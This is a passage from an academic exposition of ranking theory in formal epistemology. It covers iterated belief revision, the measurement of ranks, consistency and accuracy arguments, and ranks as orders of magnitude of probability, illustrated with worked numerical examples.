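|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | n |
| **Not-A** | m | r + m + n |

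Spohn's 1988 paper allowed infinite ordinal numbers as ranks, so its theorem also requires that m + n = n + m, which is always true for whole numbers.

The commuter's two reports meet these conditions. If she accepts the rain report with firmness 2 and the late-train report with firmness 1, "dry and late" gets rank 2 and "rain and on time" gets rank 1, whichever report came first. If she then learns that exactly one report was wrong, she still believes the rain report, because she accepted it more firmly.

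Spohn noted that the result holds under wider conditions but did not state them. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, objected that it still covers only a very narrow set of circumstances. It fails even in the Tweety example, where "bird and penguin" has rank 1 at the start, so the conditions do not hold. If the person had first accepted "penguin" with firmness 1 and then "bird" with firmness 2, she would have ended with firmness 2 in "bird" instead of 3. The later input sets the total firmness of "bird", including any support it already had from "penguin".

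### Fixing the result or fixing the shift

Goldszmidt and Pearl distinguish two ways to read a report about A. It may give the firmness that A should have once everything has been taken into account, as in Spohn's rule. They call updating on such a report J-conditioning. Or it may give only the amount by which the new evidence should move the person, whatever she believed before, which they call L-conditioning. In terms of two-sided ranks:

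J-conditioning: τ′(A) = n

L-conditioning: τ′(A) = τ(A) + L

Their example is a party to which Mary and Bill are invited. The hosts have no opinion on whether either will come, but they would be surprised to see both, since Bill tends to stay at home if Mary goes out. They then notice that Mary is very well dressed and come to believe with firmness 2 that she will attend. As a result, they also believe that Bill will not. Finally, someone reports a strong hunch, of strength 2, that Bill is coming:

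| Who comes | At first | After seeing Mary | Hunch as a shift of 2 | Hunch as a final firmness of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only Bill | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the informant knew nothing about Mary's dress or how she and Bill get on, the hosts should treat the hunch as a shift. The shift cancels their belief that Bill will stay away, and they conclude only that exactly one of them will come. If the informant had already considered everything the hosts know, the hosts should adopt the final firmness. They then believe that Bill will come and Mary will not.

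L-conditioning always commutes, whereas J-conditioning does so only in special cases. The reason is clearest in a rule that Prakash Shenoy had proposed earlier. Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, represents the evidence by a ranking function of its own, δ. One adds it to the old ranks, possibility by possibility, and then subtracts the smallest sum so that the lowest rank is again 0:

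κ′(w) = κ(w) + δ(w) − K, where K is the smallest value of κ(v) + δ(v) over all possibilities v.

The order of addition does not affect the result. For a single proposition A, δ is 0 where A is true and L where it is false. In the Tweety example, both pieces of news amount to shifts of 2, since the two-sided rank of "bird" went from 0 to 2 and that of "penguin" from −1 to 1. Applying these shifts in either order produces the ranks she had after learning "penguin".

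Given a person's starting ranks, one can always convert a final firmness into a shift and back, so the two rules can describe the same change. Shenoy illustrates this with a listener who hears on the radio that it is snowing and believes it with firmness 1. He then looks out of the window and comes to believe, also with firmness 1, that it is not snowing. Applying the same two firmnesses in reverse order would leave him believing that it is snowing. Shenoy saw no fault in Spohn's rule, because the second firmness was the listener's verdict after hearing the radio, and applying it first would be meaningless. Described as shifts, the radio report is a shift of 1 towards snow and the view from the window is a shift of 2 against it, and these shifts give the same result in either order.

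Shifts are practical because a person can withdraw an old piece of evidence by subtracting its δ, without affecting anything she has learned since. But she may add shifts only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If two announcers read out the same weather bulletin, for example, she should count it only once.

### Postulates for repeated revision

Other researchers kept to orderings and laid down general limits on how these may change. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates in 1997. In Huber's restatement, when a person learns A:

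- the order among the A-possibilities stays the same;
- the order among the not-A-possibilities stays the same;
- an A-possibility that was less surprising than some not-A-possibility remains so;
- an A-possibility that was no more surprising than some not-A-possibility remains so.

The first two postulates allow more specific or contrary news to override earlier news. For example, someone who learns that Sophia drank wine, and then that she drank red wine, should end up with the same beliefs as if they had learned only that she drank red wine. The same applies if they first learned that she drank no wine.

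Ranking conditionalization satisfies all four postulates, provided that the input does not make A less firm than before. Lexicographic and natural revision satisfy them too, so the postulates do not exclude either of the rules that Spohn rejected. Unlike them, ranking conditionalization takes the firmness of new information as part of the input. This avoids the extremes of the two ordering rules, but the person has to decide how firmly to accept each thing she learns.

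Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher tried to narrow the choice among ordering rules by requiring revisions to preserve independence. Huber thinks the idea is right but their definition makes too many propositions independent. Ranking conditionalization preserves independence as ranking theory defines it. If B is independent of A, it remains so after a person changes how firmly she believes A, because her ranks conditional on A and on not-A stay the same.

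### Can later evidence undermine an observation?

In 2009, Jonathan Weisberg objected to this preservation of independence in Jeffrey's rule for probabilities, and he later extended the objection to ranking theory. Brian Miller illustrates the probabilistic version with a person who looks at a bicycle and forms a belief about its color. Before she looks, the bicycle's color is independent of the state of her color vision. But if she later learns that her color vision is impaired, this should undermine the belief she formed by looking.

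Ranks make the difficulty easy to see. Suppose she has no opinion on whether the bicycle is red, and her rank for having impaired vision is 3. She looks, and accepts "red" with firmness 2:

| | Before looking | Input about "red" only | Input about all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal vision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not red, normal vision | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red, impaired vision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
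| Not red, impaired vision | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If her input concerns only whether the bicycle is red, "not red" still has conditional rank 5 − 3 = 2 given that her vision is impaired. Learning of the impairment therefore does not weaken her belief. L-conditioning gives the same result, so describing the input as a shift does not help.

Huber (2014) replied in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* that undermining poses no problem for Jeffrey's rule or for ranking theory. His statement of the update rules suggests how ranking theory can accommodate undermining. The rules apply to a set of alternatives only if the experience does not directly affect the person's ranks on any finer set. If the look of the bicycle is evidence of its color only for someone with normal vision, her experience affects the four combinations of color and vision separately. The last column gives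 such an input. If she then learns that her vision is impaired, "red" and "not red" both have conditional rank 0, and she suspends judgment about the color.

This defends the rule, but the person now has to supply the connection between color and vision as part of her input. Spohn had placed that step outside his theory. In 1988 he wrote that rules of belief change describe how a person's whole state adjusts to a change in one part of it, and that one cannot reasonably assess the initial change as rational or irrational. Weisberg's example makes this hard to accept, because a person who responded to the look of the bicycle with only the input about "red" would seem to have made a mistake.

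She could derive the right input by adding the proposition that the bicycle looks red. If a mismatch between color and appearance has conditional rank 2 when her vision is normal and 0 when it is impaired, conditioning on "the bicycle looks red" produces the last column. But this assumes that she first forms a belief about appearances. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* describes Weisberg's target as beliefs that a person acquires directly from experience, for which no such intermediate step is available.

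In the probabilistic debate, Gallow accepts that the existing rules fail for such beliefs and proposes a new one. Miller keeps the existing rules but argues that they are only part of an account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. Huber himself admits that something is missing, and in *Belief Revision II* (2014) he reads Weisberg's challenge as a call for rules by which a person can learn that one proposition depends on another.

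## What the numbers mean and why belief should follow the rules

Spohn introduced ranking functions as "ordinal conditional functions", calling them ordinal because he allowed infinite ordinal numbers as ranks. The name can mislead, because in measurement theory an ordinal scale is one on which only the order of the numbers matters. The minimum rule depends only on the order of ranks, but a conditional rank is one rank minus another, so the distances between ranks matter too.

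Spohn concedes in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007) that these distances look arbitrary and that vague feelings about the strength of belief would not explain them. He compares ranks to the numerical utilities of economics, which became acceptable only after von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive them from a person's preferences. Ranks need a similar derivation from something less disputed.

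### Measuring ranks by giving up beliefs

*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) shows that a person's beliefs after each series of contractions are enough to determine her ranks, up to multiplication by a positive constant.

One contraction is enough to compare two ranks. The person who knows only Tweety's name disbelieves both that Tweety is a flightless penguin and that Tweety is some other kind of flightless bird. If she gives up the belief that Tweety is neither, she stops disbelieving the first proposition but still disbelieves the second, so the first had the lower rank.

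Comparing distances between ranks takes a series of contractions. Suppose no two of the propositions A, B, C and D can be true together. The person gives up four beliefs in turn: that neither A nor B is true, that neither C nor D is true, that neither A nor C is true, and that neither B nor D is true. Then κ(A) − κ(B) is at most κ(C) − κ(D) if and only if she now disbelieves neither A nor D.

For example, let the four propositions be the four kinds of penguin in the Tweety example:

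- A: a penguin that is a bird and flies
- B: a penguin that is a bird and does not fly
- C: a penguin that is not a bird and flies
- D: a penguin that is not a bird and does not fly

The first person has the ranks given earlier. The second differs only in giving C rank 10 instead of 11.

| Belief given up | First person's ranks for A, B, C, D | Second person's ranks for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
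| None yet | 4, 1, 11, 8 | 4, 1, 10, 8 |
| Neither A nor B | 3, 0, 11, 8 | 3, 0, 10, 8 |
| Neither C nor D | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 2, 0 |
| Neither A nor C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Neither B nor D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The first contraction subtracts the smaller of A's and B's ranks from both, which leaves only their difference. The second does the same for C and D. The third subtracts the smaller difference from the larger, so a proposition that still has a positive rank belongs to the pair with the larger difference. The fourth changes nothing here because B and D already have rank 0, but it matters when B is more surprising than A and D is more surprising than C.

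These two people rank all eight possibilities in the same order, so they would hold the same beliefs after any single contraction. After three contractions, the first has no opinion on any of the four propositions, while the second still disbelieves A. An observer could therefore tell, without knowing the numbers, that the distance from B to A equals the distance from D to C for the first person and exceeds it for the second.

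The two people also differ in what they treat as a reason. Given that Tweety is a penguin, the first treats being a bird as irrelevant to flying, while the second treats it as a reason against flying. Spohn admits that people have no reliable intuitions about distances between four arbitrary propositions. He thinks they grasp reasons much better, and grasp what they would believe after giving up a belief better still.

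Enough comparisons of this kind determine the numbers. In the Tweety example, the distance from 0 to 1 equals that from 1 to 2, 0 to 2 equals 2 to 4, 0 to 4 equals 4 to 8, and 1 to 4 equals 8 to 11. Once "flightless penguin" has rank 1, the other ranks must be 2, 4, 8 and 11.

Some of these distances share an endpoint, but the test requires four mutually exclusive propositions. Spohn therefore assumes that for every proposition of finite rank there are at least six mutually exclusive propositions with that same rank. The eight Tweety possibilities don't meet this condition, but they would if each were divided by the results of three coin tosses on which the person has no opinion. He also assumes that propositions exist at all the intermediate distances the comparisons require. Otherwise someone whose only finite ranks were 0, 1 and 3 would give the same answer to every comparison as someone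 with 0, 1 and 4. A further condition rules out infinitely many equal steps below a finite rank.

### The laws of contraction

The measurement works only if the person's contractions are consistent with one another. They can be consistent even when the order in which she gives up two beliefs affects the result. Suppose she believes that Ann and Ben are both at work, and gives rank 1 to each of the other three combinations. If she first gives up the belief about Ann, she loses her opinion about Ben too, but still believes that Ben is at work if Ann is. If she first gives up the belief about Ben, she ends up believing instead that Ann is at work if Ben is.

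The laws that Hild and Spohn propose allow for this. They require the order not to matter when the two propositions she stops disbelieving, A and B, are incompatible. In that case, it should also make no difference if she first stops disbelieving "A or B" and then whichever of A and B she still disbelieves. Giving up something she does not believe should change nothing, including how she would respond to later contractions. The other laws carry over the AGM postulates for single contractions and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. Given the assumptions about the supply of propositions, a person's contractions obey all these laws if and only if they come from a ranking function.

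Huber's handbook chapter suggests that this result can justify ranking theory. If people have a duty to follow the laws of contraction, anyone who follows them must have beliefs that a ranking function can represent. This argument assumes less than one that starts with numbers, though Spohn acknowledges that ranking theory has already shaped his intuitions about the laws.

A person without ready-made ranks probably could not carry out the measurement. She would have to say what she would believe after giving up a third or fourth belief, without new evidence to guide her. An order among her beliefs determines the answer only for the first contraction. If she has nothing beyond that order, she has to invent the later answers, using the laws to keep them coherent. She would be constructing her ranks, and another set of answers might serve her equally well.

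Raising the threshold for belief creates a further difficulty. If belief starts only above a threshold z, she stops believing A once its two-sided rank is anywhere from −z to z. Spohn notes in his survey that his definition of contraction still moves the rank to exactly 0, the midpoint. The measurement then relies on the rank reaching 0 every time, but an observer who sees only what she believes could not tell whether it had.

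The theorem is better understood as an explanation of what distances between ranks mean than as a practical procedure. It shows that two people with the same order of disbelief can still differ in something more definite than a feeling. Whether people can report their ranks directly is a separate empirical question.

### No common unit

Doubling all of a person's ranks changes none of her beliefs, reasons or contractions, if we also double any threshold for belief and the firmness she gives to new information. A firmness of 8 therefore means little by itself, just as a length of 8 means little without a unit. Ratios are meaningful, however, so we can say that in the Tweety example, the person's belief that Tweety is a bird if it is a penguin is twice as firm as her belief that it does not fly if it is a penguin.

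This makes it hard to compare how firmly different people believe something. Suppose one commuter believes with firmness 2 that it will rain and another believes it with firmness 4. The second does not necessarily believe it more firmly, because doubling all of the first commuter's ranks would describe her beliefs just as well. Kern-Isberner and colleagues compare this to the problem of comparing utilities between people, where we cannot tell from preferences alone whether one person gains more from something than another does. They write that the consequences for ranking theory have not yet been investigated.

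One consequence is that testimony is harder to use. Shenoy's rule adds the ranks that represent the evidence to a person's own ranks. If the evidence is a colleague's opinion, she first needs some way to convert his ranks to her scale, because a shift of 2 on his may be a shift of 1 or 5 on hers. Probabilities don't have this problem, because their scale runs from 0 to 1 for everyone.

Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, proposes measuring disbelief by counting informants. He imagines disbelieving that Sacramento is the capital of California and standing on a busy street while passers-by tell him, one after another, that it is. His rank for the proposition is the number of people it takes before he stops disbelieving it. This works only if the informants are independent and he considers each one only minimally reliable.

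Huber grants that real informants are rarely like this. He therefore treats minimally reliable sources as a theoretical construct that could serve as a unit for expressing the reliability of any other source. But this unit depends on what a particular person considers minimally reliable, so it does not by itself provide a common scale.

### The consistency argument

We can defend the minimum rule without measuring any distances. Let d(A) be the degree to which a person disbelieves A, either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, and assume nothing about how the degrees for different propositions are related. At threshold z, she believes A if d(not-A) is greater than z. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that d satisfies the axioms for ranks exactly when her beliefs are consistent and deductively closed at every threshold. The proof takes only a few lines.

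Suppose first that her beliefs are consistent and closed at every threshold z = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

- The proposition that contains every possibility follows from anything, so she believes it at every threshold. The degree of its negation, the contradiction, therefore exceeds every z and must be infinity.
- She does not believe the contradiction even at threshold 0, so the proposition that contains every possibility has degree 0.
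- By closure, she believes "neither A nor B" exactly if she believes not-A and believes not-B. For every z, then, d(A or B) > z exactly if d(A) > z and d(B) > z, which is the same as min{d(A), d(B)} > z. Two numbers that exceed exactly the same thresholds are equal, so d(A or B) = min{d(A), d(B)}.

Now suppose that d is a ranking function and that she believes A and B at threshold z. She then also believes "A and B", because a conjunction is as firm as the less firm of its parts. If C follows from "A and B", then "A and B" is false whenever C is false. By the minimum rule, the degree of not-C is then at least that of the negation of "A and B", so she believes C. Her beliefs are also consistent. If A and B could not both be true, the negation of "A and B" would contain every possibility and have degree 0, which does not exceed z. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of beliefs,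 and to infinitely many if the minimum rule holds for infinitely many propositions.

Huber's own version uses evidence instead of thresholds. He measures the degree of disbelief by his count of informants, and proves that a person's beliefs are consistent and closed now, and will remain so whatever she is told, if and only if these degrees obey the laws of ranks. Two examples show how beliefs can stop being closed when the degrees break these laws. Suppose first that she disbelieves A and B to degree 3 each but "A or B" only to degree 2. After two informants tell her "A or B", she no longer disbelieves it, yet she still disbelieves both A and B. Suppose instead that she disbelieves A to degree 2 and "A or B" to degree 3. After two informants tell her A, she no longer disbelieves A, yet she still believes that neither A nor B is true.

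The argument is incomplete without a reason to keep beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence. In his handbook chapter, Huber appeals to the aim of having only true beliefs and, subject to that, as many of them as possible. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. If all of a person's beliefs are true, everything that follows from them is also true, so she misses truths if she doesn't believe it. Huber offers this as advice only to people who have that aim.

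The argument relies mostly on closure, which critics such as Kyburg reject, so it gives them little reason to adopt ranks. Even someone who accepts closure for her actual beliefs might ask why it should hold at every threshold. If she disbelieves A and B to degree 2 each and "A or B" to degree 1, her beliefs satisfy closure at threshold 0. They violate it only at threshold 1 or, in Huber's version, after one informant tells her "A or B". For this version, Huber has to assume that one report lowers no degree of disbelief by more than 1.

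The threshold proof also does not determine the distances between ranks. Squaring every rank would preserve the minimum rule, and Shackle's potential surprise obeys that rule too, so the proof gives no reason to prefer Spohn's rule of adding ranks over Shackle's rule of taking the maximum. Huber extends his theorem to conditional beliefs, but only by defining conditional degrees from the start as differences between ranks. He remarks that much of the content lies in such assumptions, which the appeal to consistency does not justify.

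### Accuracy and the arguments for probability

Defenders of probability have arguments of a similar form, including the betting argument. James Joyce gave another in 1998 that replaces money with accuracy, measured by how close a degree of belief comes to 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. If a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set of probabilities is at least as accurate in every possibility and more accurate in some. The betting argument depends on a link between prices and beliefs, and Joyce's depends on a suitable measure of closeness. Huber sees an advantage in his own argument, because bad prices are an inconsistency in how a person values bets, not in what she believes about the world. That advantage matters only to someone who already wants a theory of plain belief.

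Joyce's measure does not apply directly to ranks, which are not numbers between 0 and 1. In 2014, Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy avoided this problem by judging only how a person orders propositions from less to more credible. Suppose a traveller gives rank 0 to her train being on time, 1 to its being late and 2 to its being cancelled. "Late" and "late or cancelled" both have two-sided rank −1, so she considers them equally credible. Fitelson and McCarthy penalise an order by 2 for each falsehood it puts above a truth and by 1 for each tie between a truth and a falsehood. The traveller's tie therefore receives a penalty of 1 if the train is cancelled. Putting "late or cancelled" above "late" would avoid this penalty and could never add one, since "late or cancelled" is true whenever "late" is. Her order is therefore less accurate than it could be. An order based on probabilities never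 has this defect if every possibility has positive probability.

Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, respond with a different goal. They count a comparison as right if it puts a truth above a falsehood and wrong if it does the reverse, and they treat ties as neither. They compare only orders that agree on the credibility of single possibilities, because they see no way for accuracy to favor one possibility over another. Among these, the best order is the one that results from the following steps:

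1. Make the number of wrong comparisons as small as possible in as many possibilities as possible.
2. In those possibilities, make as many right comparisons as possible.
3. Repeat both steps for the remaining possibilities.

This goal favors orders that contain no mistakes in at least one possibility. The traveller's order contains none if her train is on time. An order based on probabilities can contain a mistake in every possibility. In a fair lottery with three tickets, for example, each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so the comparison for the winning ticket is wrong whichever ticket wins.

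However, the three steps alone do not lead to ranks, because they would also reward the traveller for putting "late or cancelled" above "late", a comparison that is sometimes right and never wrong. Raidl and Spohn therefore add a rule against what they call logical flaws. Putting "late or cancelled" above "late" is right only if the train is cancelled, and putting it above "cancelled" is right only if the train is late, so the two comparisons can never be right together. Neither is right if the train is on time, which the traveller finds more credible than a cancellation. Under these conditions, the rule counts the first comparison as a mistake if the train is cancelled, even though the comparison is then right.

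With this addition, Raidl and Spohn prove that, for finitely many possibilities, an order meets the goal if and only if it orders propositions by the two-sided ranks of some ranking function that gives infinite rank only to the contradiction. The result concerns only order, so, like the threshold proof, it does not support the distances between ranks. For example, ranks of 0, 1 and 10 for the traveller's three possibilities would order the propositions in the same way as 0, 1 and 2.

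The rule against logical flaws is also hard to accept for anyone who does not already favor ranks. Raidl and Spohn admit that they designed the goal with ranking theory in mind and that this rule is perhaps less convincing than the rest. They reply that Fitelson and McCarthy's penalties are also biased, because they come from a requirement about expected inaccuracy that already uses probabilities. Raidl and Spohn conclude that each plausible form of degrees of belief can be supported by some plausible measure of accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot decide between ranks and probabilities, and they do not claim that their own measure is better.

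## Ranks as orders of magnitude of probability

The laws of ranks closely match those of probability. Adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum of ranks, multiplying probabilities to adding ranks, and dividing probabilities to subtracting ranks. Spohn notes in his survey that making these replacements in a theorem about probabilities is almost guaranteed to produce a theorem about ranks. The laws match because a rank can serve as the order of magnitude of a probability.

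### Keeping only the lowest power of ε

Goldszmidt and Pearl start from the way engineers round numbers. An engineer might round 0.0307 to 0.03, keeping only the most significant digit. A rank keeps only that digit's position. To make this precise, Goldszmidt and Pearl write probabilities as polynomials in a small positive number ε (epsilon) and let ε go to zero at the end.

Suppose a proposition has probability 3ε² + 5ε³. When ε is very small, the first term is far larger than the second, so the probability shrinks at the same rate as ε², and the proposition has rank 2. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* (1995) gives the general definition: κ(B | A) is the lowest n for which P(B | A)/εⁿ does not approach 0 as ε approaches 0. A proposition with probability 0 has infinite rank.

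The laws of ranks follow from the laws of probability. Let aεᵐ and bεⁿ be the leading terms of P(A) and P(B), with a and b positive.

- If A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) is the sum of their probabilities. The leading terms cannot cancel because both are positive, so the lowest power in the sum is the smaller of m and n. This is the minimum rule.
- If cεʳ is the leading term of P(B | A), then P(A and B) has the leading term acεᵐ⁺ʳ. The ranks m and r therefore add.
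- P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, which does not shrink with ε. At least one of them must therefore have rank 0, which is the law of negation.

In the Tweety example, if each possibility with a positive rank k has probability εᵏ and the three possibilities with rank 0 share the rest equally, then Tweety is a penguin with probability ε + ε⁴ + ε⁸ + ε¹¹ and a flying penguin with probability ε⁴ + ε¹¹. The probability that Tweety flies given that it is a penguin is the second divided by the first. This is of the order of ε³, which matches the conditional rank of 3. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.001.

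The same construction works for any ranking function on finitely many possibilities. Wilson (1995), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, starts with functions that assign orders of magnitude of probability and shows that they are equivalent to kappa functions, a slight generalisation of Spohn's functions.

### Why a rank is not a surprisal

If a proposition has probability εᵏ, then k is the logarithm of that probability to the base ε. Ranks behave like these logarithms for conjunctions at any value of ε, because logarithms turn products into sums, but for disjunctions they do so only in the limit as ε approaches 0.

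Take two incompatible events that each have probability ε². One or the other happens with probability 2ε², and the logarithm of this depends on ε:

| ε | Logarithm of 2ε² to the base ε |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | 1.90 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1.99 |
| Limit as ε goes to 0 | 2 |

Adding the second event always doubles the probability, but a factor of 2 matters less as the distance between orders of magnitude grows. In the limit it makes no difference, so the disjunction has rank 2, like each event.

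Information theory has its own measure of surprise, surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to the base 2, an event with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of "A and B" is the surprisal of A plus that of B given A, and ranks add in the same way. But if two incompatible events each have a surprisal of 10 bits, their disjunction has a surprisal of 9 bits, whereas the disjunction of two events of the same rank has that rank.

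Surprisal also violates the law of negation. Heads and tails on a fair coin each have a surprisal of 1 bit. Any proposition with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has a positive surprisal, and so does its negation. Positive surprisal therefore cannot mean disbelief, because people would then disbelieve both sides of every open question. Requiring the surprisal to exceed some threshold is the same as requiring the probability to fall below a corresponding threshold, which brings back the Lockean thesis's problem with conjunctions.

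### Translating actual probabilities

The limit involves a family of probability distributions, one for each value of ε, but a real probability is a fixed number. Using ranks in place of known probabilities therefore requires choosing a value of ε. For example, a machine fault with probability 0.001 has rank 3 only if we choose ε = 0.1, so that 0.001 = ε³.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt (1994), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, give probability p the rank k if

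εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ.

At ε = 0.1, this produces the following ranks:

| Probability | Rank |
|---|---|
| More than 0.1 | 0 |
| More than 0.01, up to 0.1 | 1 |
| More than 0.001, up to 0.01 | 2 |
| More than 0.0001, up to 0.001 | 3 |

A person then believes A if not-A has a probability of at most 0.1. She has no opinion if the probability of A is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9.

Publications differ in how they treat the boundaries between ranks. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 1994) uses εᵏ > p ≥ εᵏ⁺¹ instead. At ε = 0.1, this gives a probability of exactly 0.1 rank 0 instead of 1, and exactly 0.01 rank 1 instead of 2. Taken literally, it gives probability 1 no rank, because εᵏ never exceeds 1 for k ≥ 0.

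A fixed ε also gives ranks a common unit, which they otherwise lack. Doubling all of a person's ranks and replacing ε by its square root leaves the probabilities unchanged, because εᵏ equals (√ε)²ᵏ. Two people who agree on ε can therefore compare how firmly they believe something, but only if their ranks stand for probabilities.

### Translating first or translating last

Someone who has probabilities but wants ranks can convert the probabilities first and then reason only with ranks, or reason with probabilities and convert only the result. The two methods can lead to different beliefs.

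Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.001. An alarm goes off with probability 0.9 if there is a fault, and with probability 0.01 if there is none. At ε = 0.1, the fault has rank 3, and an alarm has rank 0 if there is a fault and rank 2 if there is none.

After one alarm, the two explanations have these ranks:

- fault and alarm: 3 + 0 = 3
- no fault and false alarm: 0 + 2 = 2

Subtracting 2 from both gives the fault rank 1. The exact calculation gives

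P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083,

which also translates to rank 1. The operator should still believe that the machine is working.

Suppose a second alarm of the same kind goes off, independently of the first. A fault with two true alarms has rank 3, and no fault with two false alarms has rank 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Subtracting 3 from both gives "no fault" rank 1, so the operator believes with firmness 1 that there is a fault. But the exact probability of a fault is only about 0.89. The remaining 0.11 for "no fault" is slightly too high for rank 1, so by this measure the operator should have no belief either way.

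| Independent alarms | Exact probability of a fault | Two-sided rank of "fault", translating last | Two-sided rank of "fault", translating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | −3 | −3 |
| One | 0.083 | −1 | −1 |
| Two | 0.890 | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 0.999 | 2 | 3 |

The difference comes from the coefficients of the powers of ε. The probability of a fault with two true alarms is 0.81ε³, and that of two false alarms without a fault is about ε⁴. Translating first discards the 0.81 and leaves a gap of one rank. In the exact calculation, the 0.81 makes the fault slightly less probable, which raises the probability of "no fault" above the boundary at 0.1. The treatment of boundary cases also matters. Under the rule that Henrion and colleagues use, the fault starts with rank 2 and a false alarm has rank 1, so two alarms produce a tie on either route.

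Replacing 0.1 with a smaller ε, while keeping the fault at ε³ and a false alarm at ε², would not remove the disagreement. The probability of "no fault" after two alarms would approach 1.23ε but stay above ε, so the finite rule would still give it rank 0. The infinitesimal definition gives it rank 1 because constant factors such as 1.23 don't affect the rank, whether one translates at the start or at the end. The two routes therefore agree for infinitesimal ε, but not always for finite ε.

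If one keeps the actual probabilities and makes ε smaller, the ranks lose information. At ε = 0.0001, the fault, its absence, true alarms and false alarms all have rank 0. After one, two or three alarms, both routes leave the operator without an opinion, but only because the scale is now too coarse to express one. After a fourth alarm, the two routes give different results again. The exact probability of "no fault" falls to about 0.000015, which has rank 1, while someone who translated into ranks first will have no opinion however many alarms go off.

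Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe this as a tension in choosing ε. A value close to zero tends to produce agreement by making the ranks trivial, while a larger value produces informative ranks that may be wrong. People who use ranks in practice therefore follow what Darwiche and Goldszmidt call an acceptance rule, which means they reason as if their probabilities were extreme even though they know they are not. Whether this is reasonable depends on the size of the resulting errors, which both groups of researchers measured when diagnosing why a car will not start.

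### Infinitesimal probabilities and Popper functions

The translation can use an infinitesimal ε instead of a number that goes to zero. An infinitesimal ε is positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end. Spohn described the translation this way in 1988, following an idea he credited mainly to Kurt Weichselberger. A single probability distribution can then assign the probabilities ε, ε² and ε³ to different possibilities. No positive real number is infinitesimal, so this requires a larger number system. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, her chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's handbook, Sylvia Wenmackers gives the example of the hyperreal numbers, which contain infinitely many positive infinitesimals.

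Popper functions avoid infinitesimals by taking conditional probability as basic. P(B | A) can have a value even if A has probability 0, so a person can give up a belief that had probability 1. Spohn explains that, for finitely many possibilities, a Popper function is equivalent to a sequence of ordinary probability distributions. Each distribution gives probability 1 to some proposition that had probability 0 in all the earlier ones. P(B | A) is the probability of B given A in the first distribution that gives A a positive probability.

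For Tweety, the first distribution would cover the three possibilities with rank 0. The second would give probability 1 to the flightless penguin that is a bird, the third to the flightless bird that is not a penguin, and later ones would cover ranks 4, 8 and 11. If the person learns that Tweety is a penguin, she cannot use the first distribution because it gives "penguin" probability 0. She moves to the second and concludes that Tweety does not fly.

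The sequence only numbers these levels from first to sixth and does not record that the gap between ranks 4 and 8 is larger than the gap between 1 and 2. Like AGM, Popper functions therefore determine one change of mind but not the next. Infinitesimal probabilities do record the gaps. Giving the flying penguin that is a bird probability ε³ instead of ε⁴ would not alter the Popper function, but it would change how the person responds to a series of uncertain reports.

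Spohn proposed to fill the gap with ranked probabilities, which give each rank its own probability distribution. Each proposition then has both a rank and a probability within that rank. Suppose the person divides rank 0 as follows: 0.5 for a flying bird that is not a penguin, 0.1 for a flying thing that is neither a bird nor a penguin, and 0.4 for a flightless thing that is neither. She believes that Tweety is not a penguin, and she gives "Tweety is a bird" a probability of 0.5. In terms of ε, she keeps both the lowest power and its coefficient, with the coefficients at each rank rescaled to add up to 1.

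### Does belief reduce to probability?

Researchers who accept the mathematics disagree about how to interpret it. Goldszmidt and Pearl treat ranks as abstracted probabilities. In their view, ranks model how people extract beliefs from numerical probabilities and accept them as tentative truths. Believing A means giving it a probability of at least 1 − Cε, where C is some constant and ε is arbitrarily small. This makes beliefs deductively closed, but it also means that many small probabilities never add up to a large one. They consider this drawback acceptable because everyday chains of reasoning are short and most everyday decisions have low stakes.

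Spohn used the translation only to explain why ranks obey laws so similar to those of probability. In his survey, he gives several reasons for not reducing one theory to the other. Infinitesimals bring technical complications that epistemology may be better off without. The translation also fails for some laws about independence between sets of variables, and for infinitely many propositions. The minimum rule naturally applies to collections of any size, whereas probabilities usually add up only over collections whose members can be listed one by one.

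His philosophical objection is stronger. If disbelief means an infinitesimal probability, the betting objection to equating belief with probability 1 also applies here. A person who believes the shop is shut should be willing to stake her life on it for a small reward, since the expected loss would be infinitesimal. Ranked probabilities have the same defect, because even the weakest belief gets probability 1.

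Choosing a finite ε avoids this consequence but gives up what made ranks attractive. At ε = 0.1, translating probabilities into ranks only at the end amounts to a Lockean threshold of 0.9, so the commuter again believes that the café will be open and that her colleague will be at work, but not both together. If she translates first and then applies the minimum rule, she believes the conjunction even though its probability is only 0.88, less than the 0.9 she requires for any single belief.

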